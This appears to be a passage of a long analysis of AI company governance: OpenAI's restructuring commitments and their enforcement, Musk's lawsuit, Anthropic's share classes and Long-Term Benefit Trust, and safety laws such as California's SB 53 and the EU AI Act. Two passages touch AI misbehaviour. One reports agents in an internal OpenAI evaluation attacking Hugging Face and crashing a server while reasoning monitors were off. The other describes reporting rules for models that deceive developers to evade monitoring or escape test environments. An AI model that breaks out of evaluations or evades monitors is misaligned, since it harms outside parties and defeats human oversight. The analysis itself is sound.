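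Unlike the directors of most public benefit corporations, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they deal with "safety and security issues", so they can't justify a risky release by citing a rival's sales or OpenAI's expenses. The rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, which should also help directors defend themselves if shareholders sue over a costly delay.

The rule that directors may not consider profit in safety and security decisions still leaves them a good deal of room. The charter says OpenAI must stay at the cutting edge of AI, which takes revenue, so a director could argue that the mission itself requires a quick release. OpenAI also has not said publicly what it counts as a safety or security issue. Cutting the team that monitors its internal tests, for example, might be a safety decision or a budget decision, and the directors could consider profit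 only if it were a budget decision.

The agreements make the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee a second safeguard. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend all of the company's board meetings but cannot sit on the board. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Its right to approve the company's safety decisions comes from a contract between the nonprofit and the company. California gets a copy of the contract, but the public doesn't. If the company broke the contract, the nonprofit's directors would have to decide whether to enforce it, and most of them also help run the company.

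Senior staff of the company must also be available to meet with the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. When the nonprofit gives 21 days' notice of a major change, such as a change of control, the attorney general can hire experts to study it at the nonprofit's expense.

The memorandum is much less specific about what happens if OpenAI breaks its commitments. The attorney general could go to court under the agreement, which sets no penalty. He could also use the state's older powers over charities, since he "expressly reserves all rights". He agreed not to object to the restructuring only on condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information. If it hadn't, he could still object, but a judge would hesitate to unwind the deal after thousands of people had bought shares relying on it.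 The two officials had far more leverage before October 2025, when OpenAI still needed their agreement.

### An audit by opponents

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain published a point-by-point audit of the agreements. Its five authors, three from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and two from the advocacy group Encode, weren't neutral. They call the restructuring "a major loss for the public", and their coalition had campaigned against it. After the deal closed, the coalition's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) described the deal as contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan.

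| Auditors' verdict | Commitments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Regular meetings with the attorney general's office |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission in safety decisions |
| Uncertain | 1 | Board committees made up of independent directors |
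| Too early to say | 2 | Annual report on the mission |

Opponents of the deal looked for breaches and didn't find a definite one, which counts in OpenAI's favour. But they presumed OpenAI was keeping eight of the commitments, the largest group, because they had seen no sign to the contrary. For most of these eight, an outsider would see no sign even if OpenAI were in breach. For instance, the attorney general's office knows whether its meetings take place, but has not published anything about them.

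The best evidence that the nonprofit uses its powers comes from Kolter. In May 2026 he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said the company hadn't pushed back. Kolter was under oath and is the person best placed to know, but the auditors could find no details of when or why the committee used its authority. The committee has existed since 2024, so one or both delays may have come before the agreements. Their importance also depends on how long they lasted and which models they affected, since a week's delay to a minor model would have little effect on OpenAI, but two months' delay to its main product could lose it customers.

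The committee's hardest test was the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The California Attorney General's Office has since sued both the nonprofit and the company over it. According to the audit, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to an internal evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. The monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running on the evaluations involved. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack.

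The auditors cite the attack as a reason to rate the mission-only rule "potentially noncompliant". The attack raises a fair question but doesn't prove a breach, because the rule governs what directors may consider and the audit describes decisions by employees. Proof would require minutes or messages in which directors weighed the cost of stopping the tests. The committee's power to halt a release wouldn't have helped much, since OpenAI was still testing these models. The committee also oversees how the company develops models, so it could perhaps have required other precautions, but only if someone had told it about the problem.

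Its members are part-time directors, and the auditors found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The agreements allow the nonprofit to do much more than make grants. The company must provide the people and technology that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree about how much it needs, the nonprofit's board decides. The nonprofit could therefore ask for a dozen engineers to check the company's safety work, and if it has none, its own directors haven't insisted on getting them.

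### Nine directors on both boards

Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the directors making the request would also be receiving it. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, who joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second nonprofit-only director. Christiano once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI and later founded an AI safety research organisation, so he can probably judge the company's technical claims better than most directors. But he and Kolter can't outvote the other nine, and the agreements give only the committee's chair the right to observe the company's board meetings.

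Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. The training may help them notice a conflict, but they still have to resolve it themselves. A director might believe, while serving on the nonprofit's board, that a model needs another month of tests, and then attend a company board meeting about the revenue the company will lose that month.

Some directors also have outside interests. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are large OpenAI customers. The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics, lists a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip maker in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares. It also reports that Altman holds more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Under the 2019 rules, directors with a stake in the subsidiary couldn't vote when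 investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The 2025 agreements require most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

A stock market listing would bring in more shareholders who expect a return. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for one in June 2026 (AP, 2026). The auditors want OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's special stock and the committee's contract would both survive. Before a listing could weaken the stock in any important way, the nonprofit would have to agree and notify both attorneys general. California cannot veto such a change, so it would have to go to court to stop it.

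### The missing annual report

OpenAI also promised to publish a report at least once a year to "demonstrate its progress toward its mission". This goes further than Delaware's PBC law, which doesn't require a public report. The auditors found no such report in September 2026, and there was still no sign of one in early December, more than 13 months after the restructuring.

OpenAI may have missed the deadline for its first report, but the wording is ambiguous. The memorandum took effect in late October 2025 and requires a report "at least annually", without setting a date. If that means within 12 months, the first report is late. If it means once per calendar year, OpenAI could publish it on 31 December 2026 and argue that it had complied. The deadline for Christiano's seat was clearer, "within one year of the Recapitalization", and OpenAI met it.

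Nobody has specified what the report should measure either. It must be public, but OpenAI chooses the evidence, and no outsider has to check it. A report that counted ChatGPT's users and the nonprofit's grants to Alzheimer's researchers would arguably qualify, even if it didn't mention the Safety and Security Committee. The auditors have asked for more, including when the committee used its powers, how it learned of safety incidents, what staff it has and how directors handle their divided loyalties. OpenAI could report all of this without revealing how it trains its models. The word "demonstrate" is also slightly odd, because OpenAI may have no progress to show.

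### A donor goes to court

Ordinary citizens can almost never enforce a charity's purpose, but a large donor has a better chance. In August 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a federal court in California. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which required OpenAI to use the money for the purpose he had specified. He said its leaders had broken that trust by turning a charity into a business. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), his lawyer compared this to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos. Musk also claimed that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them break the trust.

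Musk's damages witness traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he gave. Musk wanted the money to go to charity and the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure.

Musk first had to show that he was entitled to sue. OpenAI (2025) argued in a motion that he had no standing and that there was no trust to enforce. His lawyers relied on a statute that they said protects donors whom a charity has asked for money. MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) reports that both sides were still filing arguments during the trial about whether OpenAI had "solicited" his gifts. The judge let the case go to trial, and the result didn't depend on this question. Someone who had never donated to OpenAI couldn't have made the argument about donors, although the mission is supposed to benefit everyone.

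Before the restructuring, in November 2024, Musk had also asked the court to block an early version of the deal, partly because the attorneys general had not approved it. The court refused, as OpenAI (2026) noted in a later filing. Within six months of his request, the attorneys general had persuaded OpenAI, without going to court, to leave the nonprofit in control.

### Too late

After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it immediately and dismissed the claims. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

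The law gave Musk three years to sue over a breach of trust. He filed on 5 August 2024, so he was too late to sue over any breach he knew about, or should have known about, before 5 August 2021. The American Bazaar reports later cut-off dates for the other two claims, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021, but the jury found that Musk had brought those claims too late as well.

The two sides disagreed about when the time limit for suing began. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it set up the for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Musk replied that the breach wasn't complete, or that he didn't know of it, until 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion and, he said, OpenAI removed the profit caps. But Altman told Congress in May 2023 that binding legal commitments capped profits, and in April 2025 Not For Private Gain described the caps as still in force.

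Time limits on lawsuits make sense because memories fade and investors need to know what they own, but they make it hard to challenge a change that happens in small steps. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that the nonprofit was still in control and would receive everything above the caps. By December 2024, when OpenAI proposed to end that control, the time limit for suing over the events of 2019 had passed. A new breach can start a new time limit, but the person suing must then show that the latest step was wrong in itself.

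California's attorney general has ten years to enforce a charitable trust, so the state had until 2029 to challenge the 2019 change. The attorney general has more time than a donor and a clearer right to sue. But everyone else has to rely on the attorney general's judgement, and California has already agreed, on conditions, not to object to the 2025 restructuring.

The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). They did not find that OpenAI is "a not-for-profit, mission-driven organization", although its lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the verdict meant this. No court has decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust or whether OpenAI broke it. OpenAI may well have had the better case on whether there was a trust. Its lawyer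 told the jury that no evidence showed Musk had placed any restrictions on his donations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the result would set "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. There was no sign of a ruling by early December. The judge has suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date when the time limit for suing began is a question of fact and plenty of evidence supported the jury's answer. If Musk won the appeal, he would probably still need another trial to prove that OpenAI did anything wrong.

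Musk was an awkward defender of the public's interest because he owns a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI's founders testified that he had once demanded control of OpenAI. But his lawsuit forced OpenAI's leaders to answer questions under oath. Kolter's account of the two delays and Taylor's description of the nonprofit both come from the trial, so the public has learned more about the Safety and Security Committee from Musk's failed case than from OpenAI's own announcements.

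### Could anyone make OpenAI stop and assist?

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Keeping this promise would require the company to give up nearly everything. OpenAI made it out of fear of a race in which nobody had time for proper precautions. The promise is an unusual way to end a race between two developers who would both prefer to stop but don't trust each other, because only one of them has to give way.

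| Who might enforce it | How | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The rival project | Sue for the promised help | It has no contract with OpenAI |
| The company's shareholders | Sue the directors | They would lose money if OpenAI stopped |
| The nonprofit's board | Replace the company's directors | Nine of its 11 members are those directors |
| The attorneys general | Go to court under the agreements or charity law | OpenAI judges whether a rival qualifies |
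| The public | None | No standing |

The attorneys general have the best chance of enforcing the charter, but the two states describe the company's duty differently. California's memorandum requires the company to publish the charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". A court might read this as a duty to follow the charter, or only to keep it on a website. The Delaware Department of Justice describes a firmer commitment to use the charter's principles in carrying out the mission.

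OpenAI might also be able to change the charter. The nonprofit must warn California before it agrees to a new mission for the company, but the charter is a separate document, and the memorandum doesn't cover amendments to it. If OpenAI deleted the promise, California could argue that the memorandum refers to the charter as it stood in October 2025. OpenAI could reply that it refers to whatever version is "published at" a web address.

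If the promise is still in force in 2027 and another developer seems a year away from AGI, OpenAI's directors could say that the developer isn't value-aligned or that OpenAI is just as close. Altman expected OpenAI to have AGI by the end of 2026, and a company with that expectation is unlikely to conclude that someone else will get there first. A judge would probably defer to the directors unless there was evidence of bad faith, such as a written admission that the rival qualified.

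The mission-only rule could make OpenAI's promise to give way to a safer rival stronger than it was in 2018. If giving way is a safety issue, the directors aren't allowed to consider what their investors would lose. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree that one of them will leave the market, so the directors might still need the government's approval before working out the details with the rival. OpenAI could prepare now by deciding what evidence would trigger the promise and who would assess it. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to describe any such preparations in its first annual report.

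Even a board that wanted to keep the promise would need the support of OpenAI's employees. Many of them own shares that would lose most of their value if OpenAI stopped competing. In November 2023 they overturned the board's firing of Sam Altman, even though it would have cost them far less.

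## Can a public benefit corporation or an independent trust protect a mission?

OpenAI began as a charity, so two attorneys general could object when it tried to end its nonprofit's control. Anthropic has always been a for-profit company, and no public official supervises its mission in the same way. To protect its mission, it relies on Delaware's public benefit corporation (PBC) law and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since November 2026 it has also had public shareholders, many of whom presumably bought shares to make money.

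### What Delaware law asks of directors

A Delaware public benefit corporation must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. The statute defines a public benefit as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. Economic and technological effects both qualify, so almost any business could find a benefit to name.

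The statute doesn't specify how much weight directors must give this benefit against the interests of shareholders and other people the company affects. Suppose Anthropic's board is deciding whether to delay a model for more safety tests, and the delay would cost a tenth of a quarter's revenue, or about $1.7 billion based on Mowshowitz's figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Informed and disinterested directors could defend either choice under the law's loose test, so a board may put the mission first but rarely has to.

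The requirement that directors be "disinterested" is also weaker than it sounds. Since 2020 the statute has provided that owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing. Anthropic's seven founders each hold about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price of $83, each founder's stake is worth about $20 billion, though every founder has pledged to give away 80%. Two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, sit on the board, and their shares alone wouldn't disqualify them from deciding whether to delay a product.

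The company must give shareholders a report at least every two years that covers the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, the relevant facts and an assessment. The board chooses the standards, and no outsider checks the result unless the company's own rules require it. Many other states require similar companies to publish their reports, but in 2015 the law scholar Haskell Murray found that fewer than one in ten had done so. Anthropic has published a report voluntarily.

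### Why the public can't sue

Under the statute, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. A person whom Claude harms may be able to sue Anthropic for negligence, as they could sue any company, but they can't sue the board for giving humanity too little weight. Without this rule, if the beneficiary is humanity, anyone could sue over any decision, and many plaintiffs would want opposite things. But the rule leaves enforcement to shareholders, the group with the most to lose if the board sacrifices profit.

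Anthropic's listing made a shareholder lawsuit much easier to bring. Suing an unlisted public benefit corporation over how its directors balance competing interests requires a 2% stake, which would be worth $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Now that Anthropic is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November. At that price, a thousand people who each bought 23 shares, for about $2,045, could together have qualified. Shareholders, unlike other members of the public, can also ask to inspect certain board records.

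They would probably lose, because the legal standard is so loose. An investor who thinks Anthropic spends too much on safety would face the same difficulty. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) describes PBC status as protecting the board from lawsuits by investors angry about safety decisions. That is roughly right in practice, though such investors can still sue and would find it hard to win.

### Five classes of shares

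Anthropic filed for its share offering on 26 October 2026 and amended the filing in early November. It set the price on 18 November, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Zinner reports that Anthropic also sold shares privately at the same time and expected to keep about $117 billion in total after fees. The structure described below now governs a listed company.

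| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | At most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
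| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. The founders decide by majority how to vote their Class F share. If there is no majority, Lichtenberg explains, the share's votes are split the same way as the public's. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. When only three are left, two of them could therefore direct 50.1% of the vote.

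According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic justifies the founders' control through Class F stock by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". But founder control is common at companies with no such mission. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock. Class F protects the founders' judgment from investors, and would still do so if the founders came to care mainly about growth.

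### How much can the Trust do?

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by Anthropic's lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes an original design in which the Trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. It now has the right to elect four of seven. The Trust is a "purpose trust", meaning that its trustees manage it to achieve an aim instead of to benefit particular people. Beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue trustees who neglect them, but this Trust has no beneficiaries to do so.

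The company can enforce the Trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, but the public can't. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* treats the shareholders' power as a possible way for investors to control the trustees. The critic later withdrew part of this objection in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, after hearing that such provisions are normal in Delaware and matter only if the Trust breaks its own rules.

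The filing denies the Trust's trustees any authority over Anthropic's strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) therefore overstates the Trust's power when it reports that the Trust can stop company decisions. The trustees must approve one unusual kind of risk report, but Anthropic can rewrite the policy that requires their approval. They also receive advance notice of some important actions. Before the listing, these included the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to loops. If the trustees object to a decision, their main recourse is to persuade the directors or replace them.

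Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust with the employees' help. 凤凰网, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes how this could happen. One of the Trust's four seats is "designated". If the trustees choose someone for that seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and put it to an employee vote. The founders elect three directors. If the employees sided with the founders over the designated seat, the trustees would have the final say over only three of the seven seats.

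The filing's front page is consistent with this account. It describes the Trust as "generally" having authority to elect its directors and gives employees a vote on limited matters. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a founder, sits on the nominating committee, so she helps decide whether to challenge the Trust's choice. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to do that job, but KSL reports that Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls most board seats.

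It is hard to predict how employees would vote. Many own shares, and OpenAI's staff reversed the board's dismissal of Sam Altman when they were about to sell their shares. But Google's staff pushed their company to give up military work in 2018.

The trustees have also been slow to use their power. A director in one of their seats resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in late October, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by others. Under the certificate in force before the listing, loops found, the chief executive generally breaks a tie. For about five months, then, the Trust lacked the majority it was entitled to, and Dario Amodei could have decided an evenly split vote. There is no sign that the board split this way, and the trustees could have restored their majority by appointing someone. But the right to appoint a majority is a poor safeguard if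 a seat is empty when a dangerous model is ready for release.

Even with a full board, it isn't clear who would decide about that model. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for management to defer to the board on releases. Under Anthropic's scaling policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide. The directors could still intervene if they knew about the problem in time.

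The trustees' judgment matters as much as their powers. Frazier calls choosing five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and notes that the founders helped select the first ones. Trustees now choose their own successors. The four in office this autumn were Neil "Buddy" Shah (global health), Richard Fontaine (national security), Ben Bernanke (economics) and Christopher Stubbs (physics). Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. These trustees are well placed to spot a badly run company, but they would need outside help to judge whether a model's safety tests were sound.

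### Could shareholders abolish the Trust?

When Anthropic set up the Trust, it created a "failsafe" that lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The certificate of incorporation contains no such override, and converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock requires the Trust's agreement. From this, loops infers that the failsafe must be in the Trust agreement, which wasn't public in October.

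The founders' new Class F share could change who can use the failsafe. If the failsafe required 75% of all votes (an invented figure) and Class F counted, the other shareholders, with 49.9%, could not remove the trustees without the founders. The founders would need another 24.9 points, or about half of the other shareholders' votes. If Class F didn't count, large outside shareholders would have more power over the Trust. Publishing the required percentage and which shares count toward it would settle the question.

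Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Trust's share ends up with someone who isn't bound by the mission. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, but these would then rely on the loose legal duty to balance, without the trustees who are supposed to make the board take that duty seriously.

Anthropic describes the same duty to investors on the front page of its filing. Directors must balance investors' financial interests against the mission, and Anthropic doesn't promise that the mission will take priority, even on safety. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must consider only the mission when they decide safety questions. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing understates its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares has an obvious reason to do that, but the understatement also makes it harder to accuse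 Anthropic later of breaking its word.

### Guardians who do too much

Critics of arrangements like the Trust usually expect them to be too weak. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, agree that this can happen but also warn that such arrangements can give too much power to "guardians", people whom investors did not choose but who can override investors for the sake of a mission. Investors can dismiss an ordinary director who loses their money, but a guardian answers to nobody. Nor can a company design a bonus for benefiting society, because the aim is too open-ended. Nothing in the structure therefore discourages a guardian from making an expensive mistake.

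The main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed to give independent directors, who would choose their own successors, the authority to protect the ice cream maker's social mission and brand integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations. For about two decades, the two sides settled their disputes in private.

In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Customers boycotted both companies, and several American states sold their Unilever securities. During the dispute, Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022, Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent.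 Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the directors hurt investors and also set back their own mission.

They see the same pattern in OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman in 2023, which put the whole company at risk. Afterwards, some of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers left to start ventures that could compete with it.

These examples are vivid but weak evidence. Unilever's shares also fell in January 2022 because investors disliked its £50 billion bid for another company's consumer health business, so the boycott can't account for the whole loss. A law firm concluded that OpenAI's board hadn't dismissed Altman over product safety, so his dismissal is a doubtful example of guardians pursuing a mission too hard. Fried also discloses that he has been an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes.

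The two cases fit the opposite diagnosis almost as well, that the directors had too little power to win the disputes they started. The Ben & Jerry's directors failed because Unilever controlled the operations, and OpenAI's directors failed because their staff could leave for Microsoft. One could respond by giving such directors less power, or by giving them more power over a much narrower set of decisions, such as whether to release a dangerous model.

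Fried and Reiter think a "kill switch" like Anthropic's failsafe reduces the danger, though they acknowledge that it also makes guardians less able to protect the mission. The switch protects investors, but it protects the mission only if investors are good at recognising the trustees' mistakes. Suppose trustees block ten projects, six of them rightly, and investors force through the five that would earn the most. If profit is unrelated to danger, investors will on average restart three projects that should have stayed blocked and two that should never have been blocked. The trustees' remaining decisions will be no more accurate than before. If the most dangerous projects are also the most profitable, the result is worse.

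Fried and Reiter also doubt that even wise guardians at one or two AI companies would do society much good, because other companies would take up any profitable work the guardians refused.

### Companies that follow the money

Lévesque worries that mission structures do too little. She compares Alphabet, an ordinary company, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and finds that all three resolve conflicts between mission and money "in favor of financial interest". She attributes this to the cost of frontier AI. A company that must keep raising money has to keep satisfying its funders, whatever its certificate of incorporation requires.

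Anthropic's accounts show how strong this pressure is. Lévesque reports that the company had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The $117 billion from the share sale, added to the $131 billion that Mowshowitz found in the original filing, would bring its cash to about $248 billion, minus whatever it has spent since. That is less than a third of the roughly $800 billion it has committed to spend on computing power, so it will need large sales, more investors or both.

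The Trust can stop investors from electing most of Anthropic's board, but it can't make a supplier offer good terms. Some investors therefore have little need of a vote to influence the company. According to Zinner, Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to lend it money to help pay for that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares. Google bought about $10 billion worth and still has an agreement to provide up to $10 billion more in financing under certain conditions.

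Several decisions support Lévesque's conclusion, including OpenAI's removal of its profit caps, Google's withdrawal of its weapons pledge and Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause. But she claims that these companies resolve "any tensions" this way, and a single clear exception would refute that. The best candidate is Anthropic's refusal to loosen its limits on military use, because the company expected it might lose billions of dollars by refusing. OpenAI's safety committee also asked the company to delay two models, and a delay usually costs money.

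A defender of Lévesque could reply that the refusal was good business because it won Anthropic customers and helped it keep staff. This may be true, but if every costly decision counts as clever marketing, no evidence could show that a mission mattered. A fairer test would use what the directors expected when they decided. Anthropic's public estimate of its losses suggests that it expected the refusal to be expensive, although it made that estimate in court, where it had a reason to emphasise the harm. The evidence supports a weaker claim than Lévesque's, which is that companies usually put money first when a mission would slow down their core business.

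Lévesque's argument and Fried and Reiter's lead to different remedies. Investors who accept Fried and Reiter's view should demand a way to remove guardians, and regulators shouldn't count on companies to appoint strong ones voluntarily. If Lévesque is right, a better corporate structure won't be enough, and someone outside the company has to impose consequences for abandoning the mission. The arguments are compatible, because trustees might allow dozens of small compromises that each seem reasonable, then provoke a crisis over one they can't accept.

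### Does the structure make the difference?

Nobody assigned these companies their structures at random, and they differ in many other ways.

| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1998 | 2015 | 2021 |
| Structure | Part of an ordinary company | PBC that a nonprofit controls | PBC with a trust |
| Main products | Search and advertising, with AI added later | ChatGPT and other AI services | Claude, sold largely to businesses |
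| Founders' starting point | A search engine | Fear that Google would build AGI first | Former OpenAI staff concerned about safety |

Google can pay for AI research from advertising, so it may resist investors more easily than a company with a mission written into its certificate. Anthropic's founders chose an unusual structure because they were already worried about AI. If Anthropic behaves more carefully than its rivals, the reason may be its founders, who might have behaved the same way in an ordinary company. A good structure could also be restraining people who would otherwise have done worse, and comparing the three companies' conduct wouldn't reveal it.

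Three companies are also too few to rule out luck. Ranking them by the strength of their structures and by their conduct would produce the same order one time in six by chance. Fried and Reiter have an even smaller sample, since only two companies have ever had guardians whom investors couldn't remove.

Researchers could look beyond AI, but the other listed PBCs are not very similar to AI companies. ABC News names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, all much smaller than Anthropic. Veeva is perhaps the most useful because it was an ordinary listed company until 2021, so researchers can compare its decisions before and after it became a PBC. But anything else that changed in 2021 could explain a difference, and the board of a company that makes software for drug companies rarely has to choose between profit and human survival.

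A better study of the AI companies would start by listing foreseeable conflicts, such as a failed safety test shortly before a launch, and recording in advance what each company's mission would require. Reviewers who didn't know which company they were judging could then read the board papers and decide whether the board had put the mission first. Companies would have to release those papers, perhaps years later. Another test will come when Anthropic's founders leave. If their successors still accept expensive delays when the Trust's directors ask for them, that will be much better evidence that the structure works than anything the founders do while in charge.

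## Can governments hold developers to their own statements?

The public has no say in what Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's directors do, but governments can pass laws. California, New York and the European Union have adopted laws under which developers write safety frameworks and face penalties for breaking the rules. Prosecutors are also using much older laws against misleading or endangering the public. These laws cover a company's safety assurances, even voluntary ones.

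### Writing the rules, then having to follow them

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). It applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a framework, report on the risks of each new model, and summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains.

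A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation under the California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026). Officials can therefore enforce a commitment without having to decide how safe a model should be. If a developer's framework now contained a promise like Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause training, California's attorney general could sue over a breach. The developer could avoid a breach by changing the framework first, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

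The penalty is small for a frontier developer. OpenAI's revenue is running at about $50 billion a year, or $1 million roughly every ten minutes. The company might worry more about a lawsuit than the fine, because a court can make executives answer questions under oath.

Only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework. Employees can sue if their employer violates their whistleblower rights, but ordinary residents can't. Residents also won't see much of the evidence, because the California Legislature's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* exempts developers' reports of serious incidents and of internal risks from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the state's emergency services office must produce an annual report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

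Developers also don't have to report every loss of control. Under the statute, loss of control counts only if it injures or kills someone. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* gives a broader summary, in which a reportable incident is model behaviour that causes or materially risks death, serious injury or loss of control. The statute also requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent could therefore escape a test environment many times without the developer having to report it.

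New York's RAISE Act is similar and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and allows a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Congress could still override both state laws.

The EU AI Act leaves developers less freedom to choose their own rules. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, whatever they have promised. They can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice published in July 2025, which sets out what a safety framework must contain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with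 a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

### Laws against misleading or endangering people

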